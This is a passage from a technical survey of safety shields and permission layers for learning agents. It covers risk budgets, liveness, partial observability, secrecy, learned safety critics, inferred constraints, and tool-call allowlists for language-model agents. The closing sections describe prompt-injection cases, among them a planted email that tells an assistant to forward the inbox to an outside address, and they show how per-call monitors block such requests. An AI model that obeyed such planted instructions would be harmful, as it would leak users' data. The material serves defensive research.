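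Jansen and colleagues prove that their shield leaves the lowest achievable risk unchanged in every state, but this doesn't limit the risk run by an agent that keeps choosing the riskiest permitted action. In exchange, the computation can leave out the rewards, which made the safety models in their experiments at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones. They tested the shield on the arcade game Pac-Man and on warehouse robots, and found fewer safety violations and better performance than without it.

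A designer who needs a firm cap on total risk can track the risk as it accumulates. *RECREG* (2026) does this with a fallback policy whose own risk is within the limit. At step t, the agent's action goes through only if the risk of taking it and then following the fallback policy stays below an allowance εₜ. Otherwise the fallback policy acts. The sum of the allowances then bounds the total risk. This bound is slightly too cautious. For instance, two actions with risks of 5.1% add up to 10.2%, although the chance that at least one of them fails is only 9.94%. More can be lost if the designer fixes the allowances before knowing the task, because they may be set aside for steps where taking risks doesn't help.

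The coin-tossing agent needs a layer that examines its action probabilities as well as the action it draws. If the layer is given that the coin is fair, it could permit B twice after heads and once after tails, for a total risk of 8.82%. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) shields the agent's probabilities in this way. It adds the remaining risk budget to the state and uses a learned estimate of future cost to determine which mixtures of actions fit within that budget. The method is safe in expectation, up to the error in that estimate, and preserves optimality when the environment is deterministic. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also enlarges the state and reports guarantees of safety and optimality.

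Enlarging the state this way is the most promising option for a layer that ignores the task. The layer only prevents the agent from exceeding its remaining budget, and the agent decides where to use that budget. The permissions therefore stay the same for every task, even though the best way to use the budget varies.

When several maximal layers exist, another approach is to rank them. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015) looks for layers under which every obedient agent meets the requirement, and uses penalties to measure how much each layer restricts. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) uses the average number or weight of the moves a layer blocks. A computer can then find a best layer, but someone has to set the weights. Even equal weights assume something about the task, because they treat B as equally useful in S0 and S1.

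### Requirements that something eventually happens

Suppose a drone must eventually return to base, whatever it is delivering. One layer lets it stay out for at most ten minutes, another for twenty, and so on without end. Each of these layers is acceptable, and merging any two gives the longer limit. But merging all of them gives a layer that lets the drone stay out forever, which breaks the requirement. Adding a minute to any finite limit is harmless, so there is no longest acceptable limit to choose.

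Checking pairs isn't always enough. For systems that run forever, Ramadge and Wonham report that controllable behaviours are closed under finite unions but not always under countably infinite ones. Computer scientists call a requirement that something eventually happen a liveness property. No finite stretch of behaviour can prove that an agent has violated such a requirement, because the agent might still comply later.

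If the permission layer has to be a table without memory, merging two acceptable tables can produce an unacceptable one. *Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, 2002) gives an example with three states, here called P, Q and X. From P the agent can go to Q or X, from X only to Q, and from Q it can go to P or stay. It may pass through X any finite number of times, but not infinitely often. One acceptable table forbids only the move from P to X. Another forbids only the move from Q to P, so the agent passes through X at most once. The merged table allows every move that either table allows, so the agent can circle through P, X and Q forever.

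A layer with memory can be acceptable, but there is no largest such layer. It could permit the move from Q to P as long as the agent has passed through X fewer than five times, or six, or a thousand. Any limit can be raised to permit more.

Bernet and colleagues prove that this difficulty affects every requirement that does not reduce to avoiding bad states. They model the agent and its environment as players in a game where a strategy, like a permission layer, may allow the agent several moves at once. If the agent only has to avoid certain states, the game has a most permissive winning strategy, which needs no memory. Conversely, if a game has a most permissive winning strategy, one can relabel its states as good and bad so that the strategy amounts to staying in the good ones.

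To prove the converse, suppose an endless path breaks the requirement, even though the agent could have left it and complied at any point. For each point, some acceptable layer lets the agent follow the path that far and then makes it comply. A most permissive layer would have to permit everything these layers permit, including every finite stretch of the path. But a layer that permits every finite stretch permits the whole path, which breaks the requirement.

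They also show that every such game has a layer with finite memory that permits everything any acceptable table without memory permits. The layer works by counting. In the example with P, Q and X, it permits one visit to X and refuses a second, because an agent that follows a fixed table and returns to X once could go on returning forever. In the drone example, suppose the model has 500 positions away from base. Under an acceptable table, the drone never visits the same position twice on one outing, so a limit of 500 steps allows every outing that any such table allows.

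The counter replaces "eventually" with "within 500 steps", which gives an ordinary safety requirement with a most permissive shield. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes the same change in computer security, where "nobody waits forever for a resource" becomes a safety property once "forever" is replaced with "longer than a set maximum". But the limit rules out some legitimate tasks, such as an inspection flight that has to visit each of the 500 positions twice before returning. A designer who doesn't know the drone's tasks can't be sure that any limit is long enough.

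A requirement can also leave out the deadline and specify only that success remain possible. The cat-and-mouse example has a rule of this kind, and it passes the merging test. For instance, a shield can stop a drone from draining its battery so far that it can't get home, but it can't make the drone go home by blocking dead ends.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2023) states what has to be added to a shield to guarantee that an agent reaches its goal. Every agent that obeys the paper's shield avoids the bad states. It also reaches the goal with probability 1 if it is fair, meaning that in any state it visits infinitely often, it takes every permitted action infinitely often. An agent that gives each permitted action some positive probability is fair. Many agents do this during training, when they explore at random, but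 an agent that afterwards always picks its highest-ranked action may loop forever without reaching the goal. The guarantee of reaching the goal therefore depends on the agent's policy and can be lost when that policy changes. Even for a fair agent, there is no bound on how long reaching the goal takes.

A layer could instead force the agent to return home. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that it is hard to decide when to do this, because at any given moment the agent might still have complied later on its own. One proposal assigns penalties to both violations and interference, which the layer then compares. The penalty for an interruption will usually depend on what the agent was doing.

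Engineers need to be careful when combining layers that keep success possible, because Ramadge and Wonham show that two supervisors, each of which always leaves a way to finish, can together leave none. For example, one might keep open only the northern route home and the other only the southern. By contrast, combining two layers that each prevent a named harm prevents both harms.

### States the layer cannot observe

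So far, the control layer could observe the system's state. Suppose instead that a plant has a burner and a gas valve without a sensor. Igniting the burner with the valve open causes an explosion, and so does opening the valve while the burner is lit. The control layer can lock the valve or disable the burner, but it cannot detect whether an unlocked valve has been opened.

One acceptable safety layer locks the valve and permits the burner. Another disables the burner and leaves the valve unlocked. A layer that combines their permissions allows both actions, and the plant can explode. If a sensor could detect which action had been taken, there would be a most permissive layer, which would permit either action and then forbid the other. Without a sensor, one action has to be forbidden in advance, and the right choice depends on whether the current task needs gas or heat.

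Ramadge and Wonham call a permitted set of sequences observable if the supervisor never needs to allow an event after one sequence and forbid it after another that looks the same to the supervisor. A supervisor with limited sensors can enforce a set exactly when the set is both controllable and observable. The union of two observable sets may not be observable, and there may be no unique largest set that is both controllable and observable.

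A cautious substitute is to require the set to be normal, meaning that the supervisor can tell from its observations alone whether a sequence belongs to it. Normal sets are closed under union, so there is always a largest controllable and normal set, which is also observable. In the plant, the resulting safety layer disables the burner because the valve may be open. This layer is safe, and a designer can compute it without knowing the job, but it rules out every job that needs heat.

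The loss can be smaller. In one of their examples, two vehicles share a one-way track of four sections, must never be in the same section, and make one move that no detector reports. The second vehicle has to wait at the station until the first enters the last section. It may then advance as far as the third section, where it has to wait until the first arrives. Both complete the journey, but later than they would with full information. *Coalgebra and Coinduction in Discrete-Event Control with Partial Observations* gives an algorithm for a layer that permits everything the cautious layer does and sometimes more.

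The clash in the plant arises because the layer can forbid an action that it can't observe. Most shields record every action the agent takes, which makes hidden facts about the environment less of an obstacle. Such a layer keeps a list of all the states the system could be in, given the actions and observations so far. It permits an action only if the action is safe in every state on the list and leads to a new list from which the agent can remain safe. Two such layers can be merged because the list depends only on the history, not on which layer granted the permissions.

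Carr and colleagues build their shields on lists of this kind. Updating a list requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities or rewards. So there is again a most permissive layer, in the form of a table over lists instead of states. This layer is more cautious than one with full information, and the number of possible lists can grow exponentially with the number of states. The original problem returns when several monitors each observe only part of what the agent does, such as one that observes files and another that observes network traffic.

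### Secrets

Suppose an agent must not reveal whether a merger is going ahead, and it answers "yes" to some question. Whether that answer reveals anything depends on what the agent would have said if the merger had been off. If it would have said "yes" either way, an outsider learns nothing from the answer. The requirement is therefore not simply a rule about forbidden events, although it resembles one.

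Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it works by watching a program's steps and stopping the program before a violation. Such a monitor has to judge each run by itself because it has no access to other runs. It can't wait for later steps to correct a violation, since there may be no later steps. If it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps. A policy that meets these three conditions is a safety property. The result doesn't change materially if the monitor replaces a bad step instead of stopping the program, as a shield does. Basin (2012) describes later models in which monitors can also insert and suppress actions, but these too work on the current run.

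Access control meets Schneider's conditions because a single run shows whether a user opened a file without the right to, but restrictions on information flow do not meet them. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general definition of requirements like these restrictions. An ordinary property classifies each run as good or bad on its own, while a hyperproperty classifies whole sets of runs, so one run may be acceptable only because another is also possible.

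Secrecy fails the merging test. Suppose an agent must not reveal whether a company merger is going ahead. If a layer permits only the answer "yes", the agent's answer reveals nothing, and the same is true if the layer permits only "no". The merged layer permits both answers, so the agent can reveal the secret by answering "yes" exactly when the company merger is going ahead.

Blocking more actions can also make a safe permission layer violate a secrecy requirement, which never happens with ordinary safety requirements. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. It can output either 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so it meets a requirement that the possible outputs not depend on the secret. Removing the first two options makes the system always output the secret. Similarly, if a permission layer blocks an assistant's routine daily message only on days when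 confidential talks are under way, the missing message reveals the talks.

A limit on total risk has the same structure. When an agent takes B twice, you can't tell from that run whether it always does so or tossed a coin first. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a service agreement that requires the mean response time over all runs to stay below one second. One slow response doesn't violate it if enough others are fast.

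A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule that implies secrecy and is a safety property. Schneider's example is a monitor that forbids sending any message after the program has read a file. It needs one bit of memory and no knowledge of the task, and it prevents the program from sending the file's contents in a message. But it also stops an assistant from reading a public timetable and emailing the departure time. Labels that track where data came from make the rule more precise, though a rule about labels is still a substitute for secrecy itself.

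One way to compare runs before a program is in use is to give two copies of it the same public inputs but different secrets, and check that their public outputs never differ. A difference is a visible event in the combined system, so secrecy becomes an ordinary safety property of the pair. Clarkson and Schneider prove that this works with k copies whenever some fixed number k of runs is enough to expose a violation. The method needs the program or a model of it, and must cover all its possible runs. This version of secrecy also requires the public input to fully determine the public output, so an agent that chooses its words at random fails the check even if it leaks nothing.

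Their example for larger k is a secret split into k shares, where an outsider needs every share to reconstruct it. The system must not output all k shares across its runs. If a monitor starts afresh with each session, the agent can give away a different share each time, because no single session contains a violation. A monitor that keeps its log between sessions can block the last share.

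## Shields with incomplete models or learned from data

The guarantees so far assume that engineers have a correct model of the environment. In practice, the model may leave out a hazard, or engineers may have no model and instead train a neural network to estimate which actions are dangerous. Either way, the shield will contain mistakes. These mistakes stay the same from task to task, but they do more damage on some tasks than on others, so a shield can pass every test on one task and fail on the next.

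### How a task exposes a shield's errors

Suppose a shield permits action a in state s, although a can take the agent out of the true safe set. Let W be the set of all such wrongly permitted pairs (s, a). An agent that starts in the true safe set can't fail without first executing a pair in W, because every other permitted action keeps it in the safe set. If n(s, a) is the average number of times per episode that the agent takes action a in state s, then

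P(failure) ≤ P(at least one visit to W) ≤ Σ n(s, a), summed over all pairs in W

The second step holds because the average number of visits is never smaller than the chance of at least one visit. The bound can be loose because a visit may not end in failure.

W depends only on the shield and the real environment, so it is fixed once engineers build the shield. But the visit counts n depend on the agent's policy, and therefore on its reward function.

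Suppose a robot works on a warehouse floor with three rows of five cells. It moves one cell at a time and always takes a shortest permitted route. The centre cell is an open pit, but the map that engineers used to compute the shield shows it as ordinary floor. W then consists of the four moves that enter the centre cell.

| Task | Shortest routes | Routes through the pit | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
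| Top left corner to top right corner | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Top left corner to bottom right corner | 15 | 9 | 60%, if the robot picks a route at random |
| Middle of left edge to middle of right edge | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The robot could make ten thousand deliveries along the top row without an accident, and the tester would learn nothing about the pit. Restrictions elsewhere can even cause more failures. If engineers closed the top and bottom cells of the middle column as a precaution, every route from left to right would go through the pit, so deliveries between the top corners would also fail every time.

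Test results apply to a new task only to the extent that the two tasks visit the same pairs. If the new task visits no pair more than ten times as often as the tested task does, the sum over W is at most ten times as large. The warehouse has no such factor, because a robot in the top row never enters the pit.

### Safety critics

Engineers without a model can train a safety critic, a network that estimates from experience how likely an action is to lead to failure later. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, made an early attempt to carry such a critic from one task to another. Let I(s) be 1 if s is a failure state and 0 otherwise. Their critic Q satisfies the Bellman equation

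Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action the agent chooses there. In a failure state the value is 1. Anywhere else it is the expected value one step later, multiplied by the discount γ. Q is thus the probability of failing later, with distant failures counting for less. If γ is 0.9, for example, a crash that is certain to happen in ten steps counts as 0.35. The shield permits an action if Q(s, a) is at most a limit ε.

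Training has two phases. In pre-training, the agent practises an easier task where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulator, and the critic learns from those failures. The method favours actions whose estimated risk is just below ε, since these reveal most about where the boundary lies. In fine-tuning, the agent learns the new task while the critic screens its actions. At each step the method draws several candidate actions, discards those whose estimated risk exceeds ε and picks from the rest. If none passes, it takes the least risky one.

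Srinivasan and colleagues tried this in three simulated settings. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two pits of lava, the agent fell 1% of the time while it learned. A four-legged robot that had practised running at 0.3 metres per second learned to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, about a third as often as with an ordinary learning algorithm. A five-fingered hand had to turn a cube further than it had in pre-training. It dropped the cube less often than with any of the comparison methods, though the ordinary algorithm was better at turning it.

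Running slightly faster and turning a cube slightly further are harder versions of the practised tasks, so the agent mostly meets situations like those it has met before. The paper's safety proof depends on this similarity, because it assumes that the critic is exact wherever it has data and that the pre-training data cover every state and action the agent encounters in the new task. In terms of the bound above, all of W lies outside the data and the agent never goes there in the new task. The proof doesn't cover the case where it does, which Srinivasan and colleagues leave to future work. They also tuned ε and γ in pre-training, and describe both as specific to the task and environment.

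Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, moved a safety network between tasks that differ more. Their network outputs its own action and a weight m between 0 and 1, and the robot executes m times the agent's action plus (1 − m) times the network's. To train the network, they first taught a simulated robot to drive to a goal on an empty floor, then added a grid of 24 hazard zones. Because the driving policy was trained without hazards, it kept running into them, which gave the network many collisions to learn from.

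They then trained new agents from scratch with the network in place on two other tasks, pressing buttons and pushing a box. These agents had far fewer collisions than agents without it. Their median on the button task was 608 collisions in a training run of about 64,500 episodes of 1,000 steps each. The result is encouraging, but the test favoured the network because the hazards looked the same to the robot's sensors in all three tasks. The network was also not wholly task-independent, because its own training reward included progress towards the goal to stop it from blocking everything.

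### Actions missing from the critic's data

The equation used by Srinivasan and colleagues also depends on the task through a′, the action the agent would choose. Q therefore measures the risk for an agent that keeps behaving as it did in training. If that agent is reckless, even a careful first step looks dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues reduced this problem by training the critic on the behaviour of agents whose actions it was already filtering.

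Newer critics instead ask how bad things get if the agent acts as safely as possible from the next step on. *FAITH* uses a harm function h(s), which is positive when s is a failure state and larger when the failure is worse. Its critic approximates the solution of

Q(s, a) = max { h(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

An action is safe if this value is zero or less. The equation contains no reward or task policy. Like an exact shield, it tests whether any safe continuation exists, so its true solution is the same for every task.

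The network that approximates this solution learns from examples, which depend on the policy that generated them. Engineers commonly use a policy trained for safety. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) observe in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that the data then seldom contain the actions a task policy will propose, which are the ones the network has to judge. In their example, a robot arm must pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. A policy concerned only with safety may never grasp the bag, so the network learns little about what happens when the arm drags or lifts it.

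To address this, they take half of the training data from runs of the task policy. They tested this on a fixed diagonal lift that always spilled the sweets without the filter. With a critic trained without the task runs, the filter allowed erratic movements and the arm spilled the sweets in 20% of trials. With the mixed data, the filter removed the upward part of the movement and the arm slid the bag along the table.

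In another test, a learned policy tried to pick up the bag from three starting positions. Without the filter, it succeeded in 38% of trials and spilled in the other 62%. With the full method, it succeeded in 80% of trials and never spilled. Besides mixing the data, Nakamura and colleagues had trained a smoother measure of how close the arm is to failure, which also contributed to this gain. Without it, the filter still prevented every spill, but the success rate stayed at 38%.

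This remedy makes the shield depend on the task again, because the critic becomes accurate around the actions of one task's policy, and the policy for a new task takes different actions. A critic meant for every task needs data on behaviour varied enough to cover tasks nobody has set yet.

*FAITH* widens the range in two ways. It keeps old experience, including collisions and near misses that the improved agent no longer produces. On some runs it also lets a backup policy, trained to minimise harm, take control, and it adds those runs to the critic's data. In one test, a cart has to stay on a stretch of track while the reward encourages it to run off either end. Without the backup runs, the average share of safe episodes in this test fell from 100% to 84%, with large differences between training runs. In the Circle task from Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium, it fell from 100%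 to 97.7%.

The method also works on a much larger problem, a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that walks near zones reserved for people. The share of safe episodes rose from 80.4% without a filter to 99.95% with one, and the robot kept 97% of its reward. A filter designed by hand from a simplified model was equally safe but kept at most 90% of the reward. When each episode began with a shove, the safe share rose from 21.5% to 85.5%. Some of those episodes may have begun outside the safe set, where no filter can guarantee safety.

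The paper calls its filter transferable based on an experiment that froze the filter and trained new agents with it in place. The new agents were safe in 99.98% of episodes in the cart problem and in all episodes in the car problem. But they had the same tasks as the earlier agents, so the experiment shows that the filter works for a new policy but doesn't test it with a new reward. In the cart problem, where the true safe set is known, the learned boundary closely matched the true one along the states the agent visited. A task that takes the cart to other positions at other speeds would rely on parts of the boundary that this comparison did not cover.

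*CrossSafe* covers several tasks by collecting data from all of them. Its first data came from an ordinary motion planner, with 20 runs for each combination of five tasks and five two-armed robots. Later runs used the filter four times out of five and otherwise let the planner act alone, with random disturbances. In the evaluation, a box always stood in the robot's way and the planner ignored it. The table gives the percentage of runs with a collision, for robots that the filter had trained on:

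| Task | All five robots, no filter | All five robots, filter | UR5 robot, no filter | UR5 robot, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put bread in a basket | 86.8 | 57.4 | 98 | 93 |
| Put a container on a plate | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70 | 48.5 |
| Stack two blocks | 54.4 | 34.2 | 24 | 31 |
| Serve a burger and fries | 90.8 | 55.1 | 100 | 95 |
| Stack two bowls | 19.2 | 10.1 | 14 | 17 |

With the filter, collision rates still differ more than fivefold between tasks. Much of the difference comes from the tasks themselves, since robots seldom hit the box when stacking bowls, even without a filter. For the UR5, the filter prevented many collisions in one task and few or none in the others. Collisions rose slightly in the two stacking tasks, but this could be chance because there were only 50 unfiltered runs of each. Still, a factory that used this robot only for stacking would have no reason to expect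 the average improvement seen across all tasks.

The researchers also tested the filter on robots left out of its training, and the average collision rate fell from 64.1% to 49.8%. They didn't leave out any tasks, so the experiment gives better evidence about reusing the filter on a new robot than about reusing it for a new task.

### Constraints inferred from demonstrations

A safety critic needs examples of failure, or at least someone who can recognise one. If nobody has written down what counts as failure, engineers can try to infer it from the behaviour of an expert who avoids it. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a cartoon. An agent earns reward for reaching a goal quickly, and the shortest route crosses the lower of two bridges. A lion occupies that bridge in the real world but not in the simulator. An expert takes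 the longer route over the upper bridge. Because the expert gives up reward to do this, the learner can infer that something must be wrong with the lower bridge, even if it never finds out what. An expert's detours could reveal the pit missing from the warehouse map in the same way.

The inference works only if the learner knows the reward, because otherwise it can't tell what the expert gave up. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, turn it into an algorithm that alternates between two steps:

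1. Train an agent to earn as much reward as possible under the current guess at the constraint.
2. Choose the constraint that penalises the agents trained so far most heavily compared with the expert.

When the demonstrations cover only one task, this method tends to forbid everything the expert did not do. Agents in training usually act with some randomness, so in step 1 the agent occasionally enters every reachable state, while the expert enters only the states on its own route. The constraint that best separates the two in step 2 therefore forbids all the other states. In the cartoon, it would rule out the lion's bridge and every harmless path the expert had no reason to take. This does no harm while the task stays the same, but for a new task the constraint, though still safe, may not be sufficient.

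Some researchers accept this restriction. Kim and colleagues discuss a method by Lindner and colleagues (2023) that treats all undemonstrated behaviour as unsafe and permits only mixtures of what experts have done. The method doesn't require known rewards, but an agent that can only recombine demonstrated behaviour may do very badly at a new task.

Kim and colleagues instead use demonstrations of several tasks that share one constraint. They consider only constraints that every expert satisfies, so any place a demonstration passes through must be allowed. A place remains forbidden if no expert enters it even when doing so would earn reward. They tried this on ten tasks, each with its own start and goal, using a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through with a penalty. The constraint inferred from one task included nonexistent walls that would have blocked more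 than half of the tasks. Inferring ten constraints separately and averaging them also failed. A single constraint inferred from all ten tasks together came close to the real maze. However, the same ten tasks were used for inference and evaluation, so the experiment doesn't test whether the constraint works for a new task.

In their theory, identifying the constraint for every possible task takes as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs. This number follows from treating each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts n(s, a), one for each pair. A constraint assigns a cost c(s, a) to each pair, and a policy is acceptable if Σ c(s, a) · n(s, a) is at most zero. The boundary between acceptable and unacceptable policies is therefore flat, like a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. Two points determine a line and three determine a plane, so with N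 pairs it takes N points.

The points must also lie on the boundary. Each expert must therefore be the best possible for its task, and the constraint must reduce the reward it can earn. No expert's visit counts may be a mixture of the others'. The warehouse floor has 15 cells and four moves, so the condition requires 60 such experts. A robot with continuous movements has infinitely many state-action pairs.

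Kim and colleagues regard this as too strong a requirement and prove a weaker result. If the demonstrated and future tasks are drawn at random from the same population, and there are enough demonstrated tasks, agents that obey the inferred constraint will on average be about as safe as the experts and earn about as much reward. The number of demonstrated tasks their bound requires grows with the square of the episode length. Because the guarantee concerns an average, agents may still fail at a rare task every time. If one delivery in a hundred crosses the warehouse pit and only those deliveries fail, the average failure rate is 1%.

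### Moving an inferred constraint to new rewards and new surroundings

Anwar and colleagues inferred a constraint from a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for moving away from its start but had to stay out of the area behind a fixed line. They then applied the constraint to a different robot with a new reward, for moving in a circle, and to a copy of the first robot with two legs disabled. Both performed as well as experts. Robots given constraints inferred by two simpler methods never crossed the line, but they earned even less than robots trained to ignore the line, apparently because those constraints forbade far too much. The more successful method includes a term that favours forbidding as little as possible. However, a single straight line is an easy constraint to learn, and it depends only on position.

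Later work explains why new surroundings are harder than new rewards. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that inference from experts approximates the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, which is the set D of the backward computation, rather than the smaller failure set F. Experts avoid all the states in D as carefully as failure itself, so their demonstrations don't reveal which of those states are in F.

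This is convenient when the reward changes, because a shield needs D, which depends on how the environment behaves but not on the reward. In the windy line of cells, a safe expert never enters cell 4, so the inferred constraint would forbid it. If the wind stopped for good, the constraint would still forbid cell 4 even though entering it would be harmless. Stronger gusts could make the constraint unsafe, as they could make the shield's table unsafe. The paper proposes further research on basing constraints on features chosen to be independent of the dynamics.

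*ILCL* (2025) infers rules about the order and timing of events and tests them in new environments. The comparison methods had violation rates above 85.9% in these environments, with one exception in one task. *ILCL* had fewer violations but did not eliminate them. The paper attributes some of the remaining violations to enforcement, because its training method weighs violations against reward, and a large enough reward can outweigh the rule. A permission layer that blocked the forbidden actions outright would not have this weakness, if the inferred rule was correct.

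Research on inferring rewards has also found that demonstrations need to vary. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on the finding that a reward inferred from experts carries over to new dynamics if the demonstrations come from sufficiently different dynamics. Because demonstrations are hard to collect, its algorithm chooses the dynamics in which the next one would reduce uncertainty most. Kim and colleagues varied the tasks because they wanted a constraint that would hold for new tasks. In both cases, the demonstrations have to vary in the same respects as the situations where the inferred reward or constraint will be used.

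### Testing on several tasks

Only three of the experiments above, by Srinivasan and colleagues, Grbic and Risi, and Anwar and colleagues, tried a learned layer on a reward that played no part in its training. Each used one to three new tasks. They show that a layer can be useful beyond its first task, but they give little evidence of how often it will fail on others.

Larger tests would support firmer conclusions. If a shield shows no failure in 300 independent episodes of one task, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate on that task is below 1%, because a rate of 1% or more would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Likewise, if the tester draws 300 tasks at random from everything the agent will be asked to do, runs each once and sees no failure, the tester can conclude with the same confidence that fewer than 1% of all the tasks in that population fail every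 time. This conclusion covers only the population sampled, so it doesn't extend to a new kind of delivery that a customer requests later, or to a task that an attacker chooses because the shield handles it badly.

Testers can also search for the errors directly. On the warehouse floor, trying each of the 60 state-action pairs once would reveal the pit. For larger problems, they can train an agent behind the shield with a reward only for reaching the failure set. No policy for another task can fail more often from the same starting states than the best policy for this one. If the best policy can't fail, the shield is safe for every task from those states. But training may not find the best policy, so a trained agent that never fails is only evidence of safety, and that evidence is stronger the more thoroughly the agent searched.

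Engineers have to run such a test where failures do no harm, usually in a simulator. If they built the simulator from the same map as the shield, it will also be missing the pit. An agent trained to fall into a pit will then find none, and the test will wrongly indicate that the floor is safe.

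## Tool allowlists: one list for every task or one list per task

Engineers build a shield from a model of the environment or from recorded failures. They rarely have enough of either for a general assistant that reads email, moves money and runs commands, because how harmful an action is often depends on what the user wanted. Designers of such assistants mostly rely on lists of permitted tool calls instead. They can write a single list for all tasks or derive a new list from each request.

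### Checking a tool call

A language model produces only text. To act, it writes a structured request, such as the tool name send_email followed by a recipient, a subject and a message. An ordinary program, called the host, carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads before its next step. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that permission should be decided each time the model requests a tool call, instead of giving the agent a broad credential at the start.

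The monitor checks each tool call after the model requests it and before it runs. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical design, in which each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on its arguments, such as an exact value or a text pattern. The monitor refuses any call that matches no rule.

In a simplified version of their example, a user wants an agent to summarize recent emails and send the summary to the user's own Slack account. The rules allow read_emails for the latest 20 messages and send_slack_msg if the recipient is alice, the user's Slack name. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com, and the model obeys and proposes a send_email call. No rule matches, so the monitor returns an error, and the model then posts the summary. The monitor only compares names and values, so text that deceives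 the model doesn't affect the monitor.

A list that includes send_money without conditions on its arguments lets the model pay anyone, as in the refund example. *ToolFence* (2026) therefore accepts a recipient only if the exact value comes from the user's request or a trusted record.

### The dilemma of a static list

A static list runs into the same dilemma as in the refund and inbox summary example whenever some tasks need a risky tool and others don't. Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy loose enough for every task won't stop attacks, and that one fitted to a single task is too strict for the others.

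Restricting a tool's arguments eases the dilemma but doesn't remove it. For example, a company could let its assistants send email only to colleagues. An assistant following a planted instruction then couldn't email the payroll to a stranger, but it could still email it to a colleague who shouldn't see it. The rule would also stop the sales team's assistants from emailing customers. A static list works best for an agent with few kinds of task, because the list can permit fewer actions without blocking ones the agent needs.

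The list could also require the user's approval for risky calls. However, *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that users of its programming agent accepted about 93% of permission prompts. Most of those calls may have been harmless, but people who approve nearly everything are unlikely to examine each prompt closely.

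### Conseca: a new policy for each request

Conseca, the prototype by Tsai and Bagdasarian, avoids the dilemma by having a language model write a policy for each request. The model receives the request, the tools' documentation, some example policies and the trusted context, which here includes the date, email addresses, and file and folder names. The trusted context excludes email contents, because otherwise anyone who can email the user could try to influence the policy.

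For each tool, the model outputs whether the assistant may call it, what pattern the arguments must match, and why. In one example, Alice asks the assistant to find her unread work emails and respond to any that are urgent. The resulting policy allows send_email if the sender is alice, the recipient has a work.com address, and the subject contains "urgent". It forbids delete_email because the task involves no deletion.

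When the checking code refuses a command, it gives the assistant the reason so the assistant can try something else. If its commands keep failing, the assistant gives up after at most ten attempts.

Alice's policy is narrower than a general permission to send email, but a planted instruction could still make the assistant send her files to any colleague under the subject "urgent". The policy would also block a proper reply to an urgent message with the subject "Server down" unless the assistant changed the subject.

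Keeping untrusted text away from the policy writer also has a cost. If Alice asks the assistant to carry out the tasks in her manager's email, the model can't see which tasks those are, so it can't predict which calls to allow. (Some later systems change the policy during the task for this reason.)

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on a Linux machine with ten invented users, whose folders and mailboxes held sample material. They wrote 20 tasks, such as removing duplicate files and emailing a report, and ran each task five times under each of four policies. The static permissive policy allowed every action except deletion. The static restrictive policy blocked every action that changes anything.

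| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 | Denied the inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | no |
| Static permissive | 12.2 | no |
| Static restrictive | 0.0 | yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | yes |

For the last column, they planted an email from an employee asking for all emails about urgent security vulnerabilities to be forwarded to the employee's work address. The assistant without a policy forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorise emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one that told the assistant to perform the tasks in urgent emails, a distinction no static list could have made.

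The assistant completed only slightly fewer tasks under Conseca than without a policy. It failed six tasks even without a policy, so those tasks provide no information about the policies. Of the other 14, it completed the same 12 in most runs under both Conseca and the permissive policy. Tsai and Bagdasarian attribute the drop to their simple assistant getting stuck when it was refused a step that the task didn't strictly require, such as creating an empty file before writing to it.

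The comparison with the restrictive policy is much less informative. All 20 tasks involve writing something, so a policy that forbids all writing must score zero. Tsai and Bagdasarian did not test a more sensible static list, which would let the assistant work on files and send email only to the user's own address. Judging by the task descriptions, ten of the 12 tasks Conseca completed require no email to anyone else. The exceptions are sharing a document with Bob and sending a blog post to coworkers. The static list would also have stopped the forwarding, so Conseca's advantage over it might be two tasks instead of 12.

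The security result is based on a single planted email, and the tasks are synthetic. Tsai and Bagdasarian call their results preliminary and say that a full evaluation would need data from real use. The experiment shows that a per-request policy can separate two uses of the same tool, but it gives little evidence of how often the policy will do so correctly.

### Permissions removed and permissions wrongly denied

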